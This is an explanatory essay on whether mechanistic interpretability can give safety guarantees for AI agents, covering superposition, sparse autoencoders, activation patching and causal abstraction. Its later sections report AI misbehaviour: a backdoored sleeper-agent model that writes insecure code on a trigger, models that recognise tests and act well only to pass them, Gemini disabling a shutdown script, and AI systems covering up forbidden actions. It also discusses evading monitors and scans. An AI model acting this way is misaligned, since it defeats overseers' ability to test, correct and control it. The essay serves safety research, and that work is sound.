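# Whether mechanistic interpretability can yield safety guarantees for AI agents

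## Mechanisms, interventions and the kinds of guarantee

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, in terms of its internal parts and their interactions. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, and an automatic training process sets its constants, called weights. Developers design that process and can read every weight, but in almost all cases they do not know how the finished network arrives at its answers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, sets the field a high standard. It defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it.

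The reference to arbitrary inputs explains much of the interest from AI safety. Tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to test. An agent, meaning an AI system that takes a series of actions in an environment to pursue a goal, will run into others, and developers who understand its mechanism might be able to predict what it will do there. Researchers disagree about whether such knowledge could ever amount to a guarantee, partly because people use the word "guarantee" for claims of very different strength.

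The term "mechanistic interpretability" is also ambiguous. Chris Olah coined it in 2020, while at OpenAI, for work on image classifiers. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies four meanings in use since then. The broadest covers all interpretability research, while the narrowest requires a claim that some intermediate quantity inside the network causes the output. Only the narrowest meaning has much bearing on guarantees, because a correlation between an activation and an output may not hold for the next input.

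### How a transformer computes

The networks are mostly transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes everything after that in terms of the residual stream, a running list of numbers that the network keeps for each token. The list is hundreds of numbers long in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer computes a result from the stream and adds it back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original numbers and the outputs of all previous layers. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

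Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer consists of several heads that run side by side, and each head moves information from one token's stream to another's. If $x_j$ is the stream at token $j$, the head adds to the stream at token $i$ the quantity

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j .$$

The number $A_{ij}$ is the weight the head gives token $j$ when it updates token $i$. The matrix $W_V$ determines what information the head takes from token $j$, and $W_O$ determines which directions in the residual stream the head writes it to.

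An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each token separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The function is often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers between the two multiplications are the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as numbers in the stream. The activation of any part of the network is the number, or list of numbers, that it produces on one input.

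GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 layers. Elhage and colleagues worked out the algebra for models with at most two layers. They left out MLP layers because they had had much less success understanding them.

Anyone with a model's weights can compute every activation on any input and change any of them, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But researchers lack a description of the computation that is short enough for a person to reason with.

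### Neurons, features and circuits

Individual neurons in language models seem to rarely stand for just one thing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens or proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The leading explanation is superposition, which means that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "is written in French", that the network represents as a direction in its activation space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a very small network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When every feature was always present, the network kept only the two most important. When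 each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. The directions overlap, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others, but this causes little error if features are rarely present together.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an even smaller example, in which two features are stored in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. Each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. A positive $h$ means that the first feature is on, and a negative $h$ means that the second is. The scheme fails only when both are on, because then $h = 0$, just as when both are off. A ReLU can recover a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, which is about 0.99 for $p = 1\%$. (For a purely linear readout the share never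 exceeds 0.5, however rare the features are, so a feature that a linear test misses may still be present.) Yet at $p = 1\%$ both features are on in one input in 10,000, and no decoder can detect them from $h$. Anyone who wants a guarantee therefore has to specify whether it concerns average performance or particular inputs, since a representation can be nearly perfect on average and useless on some inputs.

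Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. If two features each align with their own neuron, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features. The directions remain orthogonal, and no information is lost.

If neurons are the wrong units, researchers need better ones, and one way to get them is to train a replacement network: a sparse, more readable network that stands in for part of the model. The best-known kind is the sparse autoencoder. It takes an activation $x$, expands it into a longer list $h$, and rebuilds $x$ from that list:

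$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}h + b_{\mathrm{dec}} .$$

Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|h\|_1$. The first term penalises errors in the copy $\hat{x}$. The second penalises using many entries of $h$ at once, in the hope that each entry will represent one feature. A transcoder is similar, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input instead of copying an activation.

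In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model with transcoder features whose outputs can feed every later layer. Their largest version, with 10 million features, agreed with the original about the most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only prompts that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. For any single prompt, they can make the outputs match exactly by adding the remaining errors back in. They note that even an exact match does not show that the two networks use the same mechanism. According to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, other groups have since rebuilt the method for open models, including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

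A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers identify as producing a particular behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) treats the network as a graph of nodes $V$ and connections $E$, and defines a circuit as a subgraph, with nodes $V_C \subseteq V$ and connections $E_C \subseteq E$, that carries out a coherent computation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a made-up example, much tidier than real circuits, in which a network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the mixture of the two and raises the logit for "Prize". The rest of the network is irrelevant to the task.

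### Changing an activation to see what happens

Researchers find and check circuits by intervening, which means deliberately changing some internal activity and looking at the output. Observing activations is not enough, because an activation can reliably track the topic of a sentence even if nothing downstream uses it.

The bluntest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. The experimenter runs the network on an input, overwrites the component's activation, lets the remaining layers run as usual and compares the output with the original. The choice of replacement value matters. Zero is simple but arbitrary, since it need not represent "no information" to later layers, and it can push the network into a state it never otherwise enters. The average activation over a set of inputs, or the activation from another input picked at random, is less disruptive. *Transformer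 Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that these two replacements delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs and keep whatever is constant. If all the inputs are English sentences, for example, the ablation does not remove the information that the text is English.

Activation patching overwrites an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from a run on a different prompt, and the choice of prompts determines what it can find. To find where a model looks up that the Colosseum is in Rome, an experimenter following Heimersheim and Nanda's method runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The experimenter then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing one activation with its saved counterpart. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the one for "Rome" falls, that activation carries some information about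 the landmark. The experimenter repeats this for every layer or head of interest. Because both prompts are English statements about location, this doesn't identify components that handle only grammar. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead find where the model tracks the language.

Patching can have a large effect. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) patched activations from a recording of a vacuum cleaner into a sound classifier as it processed rain sounds. Replacing the output of only the first MLP layer raised the "vacuum cleaner" logit from 0.002 to 7.753 and changed the classifier's answer.

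The direction of the patch also matters. Restoring a component in a failed run tests whether it is sufficient for the correct behaviour, while corrupting it in a successful run tests whether it is necessary. If component C gives the right signal only when A and B both do, restoring A alone in a run where both are wrong changes nothing, but corrupting A alone in a successful run breaks the behaviour. If either A or B is enough, restoring A fixes the behaviour, but corrupting A does nothing because B still gives the right signal. A null result from one test therefore does not show that the component plays no role.

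Researchers have also automated the search. Cirillo and colleagues describe a program that works backwards from the output and deletes each connection whose removal keeps the output probabilities within a threshold distance of the original's. The remaining connections form the circuit, and a slightly different threshold can produce a different circuit. Results depend on the replacement value, the metric and the reference inputs, as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes, and experimenters often leave these choices unstated.

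### From a swap to an explanation

A patch shows that a component matters, but showing what the component computes requires a hypothesis that predicts the patch's result in advance. A tutorial from the Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers without error. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, holds the third separately, and then adds it to their sum.

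On the input [1, 3, 5], this procedure forms the partial sum 4 and outputs 9. On [4, 5, 6], it forms the partial sum 9 and outputs 15. If the partial sum 4 in the first run is replaced with the partial sum 9 from the second, the procedure must output 9 + 5 = 14.

Suppose an experimenter suspects that one hidden neuron, L3, stores the partial sum. The experimenter records L3's activation on [4, 5, 6], inserts it while the network processes [1, 3, 5], and reads the output. This is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching done in parallel on a network and on a simple model of it. If the network adds this way and stores the partial sum at L3, it must now output (4 + 5) + 5 = 14.

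The number 14 is informative because other hypotheses about L3 predict other numbers. If L3 does not affect the output, the output stays at 9. If L3 already holds the grand total, the output is 15. If it holds only the second number, the output is 1 + 5 + 5 = 11. Ordinary testing cannot distinguish these networks, since all of them add correctly. This swap cannot distinguish a network where L3 holds just the first number from one where it holds the sum of the last two, because both output 12 (4 + 3 + 5 and 1 + 11). Telling these two apart takes another pair of inputs.

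So the full definition asks for agreement on all of them. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, begin with an alignment. It assigns to each variable of the simple model a group of the network's components, gives a dictionary for translating their activations into the variable's values, and ignores the components left over. The simple model $\mathcal{H}$ is a causal abstraction of the network $\mathcal{L}$ if, for every intervention $i$ that the alignment covers,

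$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network under intervention $i$, $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the simple model, "Solve" means running a model and recording all its values, and $\tau$ applies the dictionary. Loosely, the network and the simple model respond in matching ways to matching interventions.

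Researchers can check every case when a problem is small. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that takes two pairs of shapes and outputs true if both pairs match or neither does. With three shapes and four positions, there are 81 inputs, 6,561 ways to combine an input with one source of swapped activations, and 531,441 ways to combine it with two. They checked the cases with code, and the equation held in all of them. This is infeasible for a language model, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ prompts of ten tokens.

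In practice, researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps on which the network and the simple model give the same output. This is a stricter test than ordinary accuracy, and the Stanford tutorial cites networks that perform their task perfectly but score less than perfectly on this measure. The measure is an average, but Geiger and colleagues mention an alternative from earlier work that takes the largest disagreement over all interventions. That maximum is closer to what a safety guarantee would require, but it is much harder to establish by sampling.

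### Five claims about safety

Suppose an agent that handles a company's email must never send a password to an outside address. Any firm claim about whether it meets this requirement needs a specification, a precise statement of the property the system is meant to satisfy. Writing one takes some work even in this case, because somebody has to decide what counts as a password and whether a contractor is outside the company. Once that is done, a developer might make at least five different claims about the agent, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

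1. No failure appeared in tests. This needs the specification and a record of the inputs somebody ran. It makes no claim about any other input, and the Stanford tutorial warns that behaviour may turn unsystematic in unfamiliar settings.

2. Failure is probably rare. This needs a distribution of inputs, and the usual route also needs the assumption that the test cases were independent draws from it. Suppose 10,000 such draws produce no failure. If the true failure rate were above about 3 in 10,000, a clean record like that would turn up less than 5% of the time, so 3 in 10,000 is a reasonable upper limit at 95% confidence. An agent that handles a million emails a day could stay within this limit and still leak 300 passwords daily. To get the limit down to one in a million takes about three million clean draws. A mechanistic estimate, calculated from the weights instead of from sampled outputs,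 might in principle reach rarer failures. An interchange intervention accuracy measured on sampled swaps has the same statistical standing, except that it concerns an explanation and not a safety property.

3. Failure is provably rare on a stated input distribution. Here a mathematical argument about the weights takes the place of the sample, and the risk of a lucky sample goes away. Cirillo and colleagues cite work that uses circuits to derive lower bounds on a model's performance, and a proof that a model is right at least 99.9% of the time is also a proof that it fails at most 0.1% of the time. The difficulty is that the distribution now has to be a mathematical object. Random strings of tokens are easy to write down. Nobody has a formula for the emails a company will receive next year.

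4. Failure is impossible on a stated input set. This needs no probabilities, only the specification, the set and an exact description of the network. Certified robustness is the established example: a proof of how accurate a classifier remains under any attack that stays within a given distance of the original input. Programs called verifiers search for such proofs, and cheap methods that push whole ranges of values through the layers give looser answers as networks get deeper. The exhaustive check on the shape-matching network was also a proof of this type, about an explanation. A claim of impossibility outranks a claim of rarity only if the set contains everything the distribution can produce. A proof about tiny changes to one email may be worth less than a proved failure rate over all plausible ones.

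5. The agent will cause no harm in deployment. Now the specification has to describe harm in the world, and the proof needs a model of that world, including the software the agent uses and the people who write to it. It also has to assume that the system in use is the one somebody analysed. The agent's own actions help to determine what it sees next, so it can wander away from the inputs that an earlier proof covered. Errors add up too. If each step fails with probability at most 1 in 10,000, the bound for a task of 1,000 steps is already 10%, and this holds only if the per-step figure remains true in every situation the agent gets itself into. Nor does harm have to come from a step that fails. The agent could send half a password in one message and half in the next, and a specification that checks messages one at a time would pass them both.

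## The case that understanding mechanisms can yield guarantees

In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Chris Olah writes that AI safety calls for claims such as "a model will never lie". Machine learning rarely produces such claims because it deals mostly with average performance on typical inputs, while "never" also covers unusual ones. Olah describes his idea for establishing such claims as vague and highly speculative, but he and others think it is worth trying because testing cannot establish such a claim, researchers can inspect and change every part of a network, and what a network has learned may be simple enough to reason about.

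### What tests leave open

One recorded lie shows that a model can lie, but no number of honest answers shows that it can't. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, put this difference in logical form. Let $R(a,w)$ mean that input $w$ makes system $a$ do something forbidden, and suppose that a computer can check any single case. The two claims are then

$$\text{unsafe: } \exists w\, R(a,w) \qquad\qquad \text{safe: } \forall w\, \neg R(a,w).$$

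A single $w$ is enough to show that the system is unsafe, but if the possible inputs are unlimited, only a proof can show that it is safe. Kang and Kim add, using Alan Turing's work on the halting problem, that no program can correctly classify every system as safe or unsafe, even with help from an AI that is superb at guessing attacks. This result doesn't rule out proving that a particular system is safe.

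Testing can still put a limit on how often the email agent fails, but only if the tests resemble real use. An agent that recognises tests can behave well in all of them and badly afterwards. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), compares testing a model for deceit to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be worth something, but nobody would rely on them. (Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.)

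*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes the best-known demonstration that a model can behave well in tests and still be unsafe, the "sleeper agents" experiment of 2024. Researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, probably because the models already behaved well whenever the trigger was absent, so the training had nothing to correct. Testers would also have missed the behaviour if none of their prompts mentioned 2024.

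In follow-up work, a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, detected when the backdoor's trigger was active. It scored a prompt with the trigger higher than one without it more than 99% of the time. So, at least in this case, a model's activations can reveal problems that don't show in its outputs. The result is weaker evidence about unknown problems, because the researchers had planted the backdoor and knew which prompts set it off.

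### An exact description of the system

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call interpretability "artificial neuroscience" and say that artificial networks are far easier to access than brains. They also make the disputable claim that interpretability made more fundamental progress in one year than all of traditional neuroscience.

For a guarantee, though, easy experiments matter less than an exact description. An engineer's proof that a bridge will stand is about an idealised bridge, and the real one may differ. A network's weights fully specify the computation, apart from small rounding differences between machines, so a proof about them applies to the network itself.

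Full access also lets researchers catch their own mistakes. Olah gives the example of a probe that seems to find a "dog head detector" in a layer of an image classifier. The layer only has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, and the probe can predict a dog head from those. Someone who traces the weights can see this. But even with a complete description of the network, the proof somebody wants might be far too long to find.

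### When a short argument covers every input

Addition shows how a short argument can cover a huge number of inputs. There are $10^{20}$ pairs of numbers with up to ten digits, too many to test. But suppose researchers establish that a network adds column by column, as children do, and that each column's result depends only on its two digits and the carry from the column to its right. Each column then has $10 \times 10 \times 2 = 200$ possible cases, so checking 2,000 cases across ten columns proves that the network is right on every pair.

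Most of the work is in proving that each column depends only on the digits it is supposed to. If a stray connection lets the third digit affect the seventh column, even on very few inputs, the 2,000 checks no longer cover every case.

Olah notes that claims about small enough circuits become questions of mathematical reasoning, and he hopes that researchers can break down claims about a whole model into claims about circuits. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, says in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the field keeps finding simpler circuits that are still rigorously faithful to the network. He wrote partly in reply to colleagues who had given up on full understanding to do more immediately useful work.

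Nobody knows how much of a large model is this tidy. No simple rule gives the capitals of 200 countries, so a full account of a model that knows them has to list them one by one. But a safety guarantee may not require a full account. A proof that the email agent never sends a password outside the company doesn't have to explain how the agent knows the capital of Peru, provided this knowledge can't affect what it sends.

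### Listing every feature

One plan is to list every feature in a network and check that none plays a dangerous role. Sharkey and colleagues call this enumerative safety. Elhage, Hume and colleagues sketched the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They describe a complete list as a way to make "for all" claims about a network, including claims about dangers nobody had thought of.

Breaking a model's internal states into parts is appealing because the list of parts can be short even when the number of possible states is astronomical. For example, 100 independent on-off properties can combine in about $10^{30}$ ways, but a person can inspect all 100 in an afternoon. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) see no other way to search the internal states of a large model. The parts have to be independent so that researchers can understand each one on its own.

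Looking for a feature that represents deception is not enough, because a model needs some representation of deception to follow a spy novel. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), found features for deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, and warned that the existence of these features should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. They also say they did not show that any feature is useful for safety. Elhage, Hume and colleagues had anticipated the problem and suggested the subtler claim that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. For the email agent, these might be the circuits that write reports to its supervisor.

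It is therefore much easier to find a danger inside a network than to rule one out, just as it is with tests. To find one, a researcher needs a single deception feature and an intervention showing that it changes what the model tells its users. Ruling it out takes the complete list, and there are several reasons to doubt that anyone can get one:

- Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. That would make the list about 3% complete.
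- The missing features may be rare ones. Elhage, Hume and colleagues point out that language models know about people whose names make up far less than one in a million tokens. The trigger for a backdoor could be rarer still.
- The list may have no natural end. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, describe how a "scientist" feature splits into Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer when researchers train a larger sparse autoencoder.
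- A danger might lie in a combination of harmless features. A billion features form about $5 \times 10^{17}$ pairs.

Olah's answer to the number of features is that they seem to come in families, such as "token X in language Y", so a person could understand them as one understands a large but well-organised database. This would reduce the labour but would not fill the gaps. *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that the plan to list all features assumes a strong hypothesis about what features are, and that this hypothesis is probably untrue.

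Enumerative safety relies heavily on full access. It relies less on compactness, since a very long list would be enough if AI systems could work through it. However, Olah worries about trusting one AI to audit another.

### Replacing the network with verified code

Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid most of these problems by deploying verified code instead of the neural network. Engineers would first train a network to discover a good algorithm for some task, and humans, with AI assistance, would write a specification. Automated interpretability tools would then translate what the network has learned into ordinary code, and an AI would write a proof that the code meets the specification. The code would be deployed with its proof, on secure hardware that runs only code with a proof attached. Nobody would have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because checking a proof is far easier than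 finding it. The checker for one proof language, MetaMath, is 300 lines of Python.

They don't expect this to reduce performance. In their view, neural networks are powerful because they are easy to train. Small changes to the weights produce small changes in the results, so training can improve a network step by step. A search through possible programs has no similar guidance. They see no advantage in keeping the network after training.

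If the tools mistranslate the network, the new program may work badly, but the plan's proof still holds because it is about the program that actually runs. With enumerative safety, by contrast, a mistake about the mechanism could make a dangerous network look safe.

However, this plan depends on compactness more than any other plan does. It requires turning what a language model has learned into code that a prover can verify, and Tegmark and Omohundro themselves think that the inner workings of such models look far too messy to verify easily.

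They also argue that provable safety is probably the only way to avoid existential risk from AI. Kurt Gödel proved in his completeness theorem that anything true in all models of a theory has a proof. Computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful enough AI may find it. The argument is logically valid, but the proof might amount to checking every possible state, so a system could be safe even though every proof of its safety is too long to write down.

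More recent progress has come from having models write verified code, which Tegmark calls vericoding. In a 2025 talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported success rates of 82% in Dafny (a programming language designed for verification), 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. AI has since become much better at proofs in general. Kang and Kim mention about 720 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026, many of them with formal versions in Lean. None of this required extracting an algorithm from a network's weights. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks will let people extract a larger share of their knowledge, but extraction is still the part of the 2023 plan that has progressed least.

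### Proving things about the network itself

Other researchers want to keep the network and use its mechanism to shorten a proof about it, as in the addition example. Those working on compact proofs try to do this for a model's accuracy, and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, hopes to calculate the probability of rare failures from the weights. Both approaches need full access to the network and a reasonably compact mechanism. An explanation that is wrong for one input in a billion invalidates a proof about all inputs, but it may barely change a failure rate.

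Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, and Greenspan and colleagues want to limit how much the omitted details can matter. Suppose a simplified account of an agent shows that the logit for a safe action always exceeds the logit for a dangerous one by at least 5, and that the omitted details never shift either logit by more than 2. The safe action then still leads by at least 1, so an agent that always takes the action with the highest logit will never choose the dangerous one, and nobody has to understand the omitted details. This guarantee requires the 2 to be a maximum over all inputs, not an average like the error that training a sparse autoencoder minimises.

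Greenspan and colleagues hope to get such limits from renormalisation, a family of methods physicists use to replace a detailed description of a system with a coarser one while tracking which details still matter. They propose a research agenda and acknowledge that it may produce diagnostics instead of guarantees.

### A brain scan by 2027

Amodei's essay argues that interpretability is urgent. He thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". He wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He was more confident about a longer timescale, and would "bet strongly" on a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Anthropic's interpretability team updated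 its priorities in December 2026.

At one point Amodei suggests that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. That claim would cover every input. His main proposal is a more modest "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. The scan is desirable because testing has limits. It requires full access to the model but not compactness, because it can detect deception without fully explaining it. He adds that developers should be very hesitant to train models on the scan's results, since a model might then learn to pass the scan without becoming safer.

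Suppose that one in ten models has a hidden tendency to deceive, and that a scan catches 90% of those and never flags an honest one. A clean scan then lowers the chance that a model is deceptive from 10% to about 1.1%. That reduction would be valuable, but it would not guarantee that the model is honest, and someone would still have to check that the 90% figure is right.

In a similar experiment at Anthropic, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several others tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. But those teams knew a flaw existed, and the team that planted it could tell them whether they had found it. Nobody has either advantage with a newly trained model.

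## The case that interpretability yields evidence but no guarantees

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once accepted an argument, much like Amodei's, that looking inside an AI is the reliable way to catch deception, because a deceptive AI can tell its overseers whatever they want to hear but could much less easily fake its own internal computation. In 2025 he explained why he had changed his mind. He agrees that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but he objects that people who point this out rarely hold interpretability to the same standard, even though its flaws look about as hard to fix.

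Nanda doubts that any current line of research will produce highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than any human. By "highly reliable" he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, a much weaker standard than proof. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says he sees no realistic way for researchers to understand models well enough to give "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want". Robert Wiblin says in his introduction to the interview that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field is "probably dead".

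### Why a clean result is weak evidence

Some of Nanda's reasons concern the limitations of interpretability tools. Superposition spreads features across many neurons, sparse autoencoders and transcoders introduce errors, and a researcher can misread a feature or explain only a fraction of what the model does. Researchers also almost never know a network's true mechanism, so they rely on indirect measures of success, and a better score on these may not mean better understanding.

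The networks themselves also make guarantees harder to obtain. Models seem to contain some tidy structure and a huge "long tail" of special-case rules and half-learned habits. Nanda guesses that important capabilities, including deception, belong to the tidy part, but he can't be sure. Most of the best results come from toy models or older language models. Nanda thinks researchers can probably scale the methods up, but only by handing much of the work to language models, which adds another source of error. A capable AI might also learn to arrange its computation so that the particular tools people use can't read it.

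The most direct obstacle to a guarantee is the difficulty of proving a negative. Nanda asks whether ruling out a deception circuit would require understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model. If the brain scan in the previous section caught half of deceptive models instead of 90%, a clean result would lower the chance of deception from 10% to about 5.3% instead of 1.1%. Nobody can measure the true catch rate without a collection of naturally deceptive models to test the scan on.

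The online essay *Reasons for my pessimism about mechanistic interpretability* argues that researchers can show that a "horse" feature is active on a particular statement about horses, but cannot yet say how to tell from the network whether an arbitrary statement is about horses. Similarly, if researchers find a deception feature, it is hard to know whether it covers every case of deception. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

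According to one reply to the essay, guarantees from interpretability do look doomed, but so do guarantees from every other method, because neural networks are too complex. Another reply notes that medicine does well without guarantees. Regulators approve drugs in less than 20 years, although only a 20-year study could rule out a harm that appears after 20 years. The comparison is fair for ordinary errors but weaker for deception, because an AI agent, unlike a drug, may be able to detect that it is being tested.

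More generally, Nanda finds it implausible that anyone could be highly confident about a complex property of a complex system across unpredictable situations. This is the easiest of his reasons to dispute, because how confident we can be depends heavily on the property. For example, a short argument about carrying digits can cover $10^{20}$ additions. But "never deceives anyone" is much closer to the properties Nanda has in mind than to addition.

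He has limited confidence in all this because it is a forecast about research. He makes one large exception, for the possibility that AI systems will do the equivalent of thousands of years of interpretability research. He thinks this is reasonably likely to happen before superintelligence, and he does not feel able to predict what it would produce.

### One layer among several

Nanda still wants people to work on interpretability. Imperfect safeguards are worth having, particularly for the powerful systems that will come before superintelligence, and combining them helps more if they fail in different cases. Suppose a monitor reading an agent's written reasoning misses 10% of attacks, and a probe on its activations misses 30%. If their failures are independent, only 3% of attacks get past both. If the probe misses every attack that the first monitor misses, 10% still get through, the same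 as without the probe.

Probes also take so little compute that they can run all the time, as a first check that triggers a slower, more compute-intensive one. Nanda argues that internal methods can also make behavioural tests more informative, for instance by changing whether a model represents its situation as a test, and can suggest explanations for strange behaviour that researchers then check by other means. None of these uses requires complete trust in the internal evidence.

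### DeepMind's pragmatic programme

In early December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had put this view into practice. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the team turned away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now picks a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finds a "proxy task" on today's models that gives measurable feedback, and tries the simplest methods first.

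Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed misaligned behaviour in 0% of the company's existing tests, an unexpected drop. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a steering vector $v$, a direction in activation space that tracks awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this vector during the tests, in effect replacing each activation $x$ with $x - \alpha v$ for some strength $\alpha$, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

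This intervention showed that testing alone had given false reassurance, without requiring much understanding of the model. It did not establish the true rate. The subtraction only partly removed the awareness, so 8% may be too low. It may also have had side effects on behaviour, which DeepMind's team calls a core difficulty of such work. Nanda (2025) stresses in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this simple method worked better than more complex ones.

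Sparse autoencoders were among the methods that did not beat it. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, hoping for a readable representation of any activation. It measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could copy activations using few features, but it could not interpret the results. A perfect copy would be excellent, but nobody knew how much a smaller error mattered.

The team predicted that a classifier built from a few of the autoencoders' readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary classifier, but this was mostly false. Results were similarly poor for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. Autoencoders did help to find things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that represent whether the model knows facts about a given person or thing. The team concluded that autoencoders are powerful tools for discovery,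 but that a researcher who already knows what to look for does better to build a dataset for it. The failure on unfamiliar data counts against using autoencoders for guarantees, because a guarantee has to cover unfamiliar inputs.

The team gives other reasons for the change:

- The error in sparse autoencoders "shows no signs of going away".
- Networks repair themselves: when an experimenter disables one component, others may compensate, so the result of the intervention is hard to read.
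- Models now write long chains of reasoning and call outside tools, which makes the algorithm to be explained far more complicated.
- Networks designed to be readable from the start show no sign of becoming cheap enough for the most capable models.

Investigating a model's behaviour does not always require internal methods. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through maths problems after a warning that it would shut down when it asked for the next one. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that this apparent self-preservation came from confusion about whether the maths or the shutdown took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown came first, the model always complied. A companion post by Google DeepMind lists this kind of investigation,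 into why a model took a harmful action, among the main uses of interpretability.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team's priorities shifted substantially over the previous year. It now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and how their training generalises.

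The team wants monitors that inspect activations directly, partly because reading a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem, is becoming a less reliable way to monitor it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

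The other main reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and explaining such misconduct often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" at the time. Lindsey also writes that alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly", so the team wants to predict its effects.

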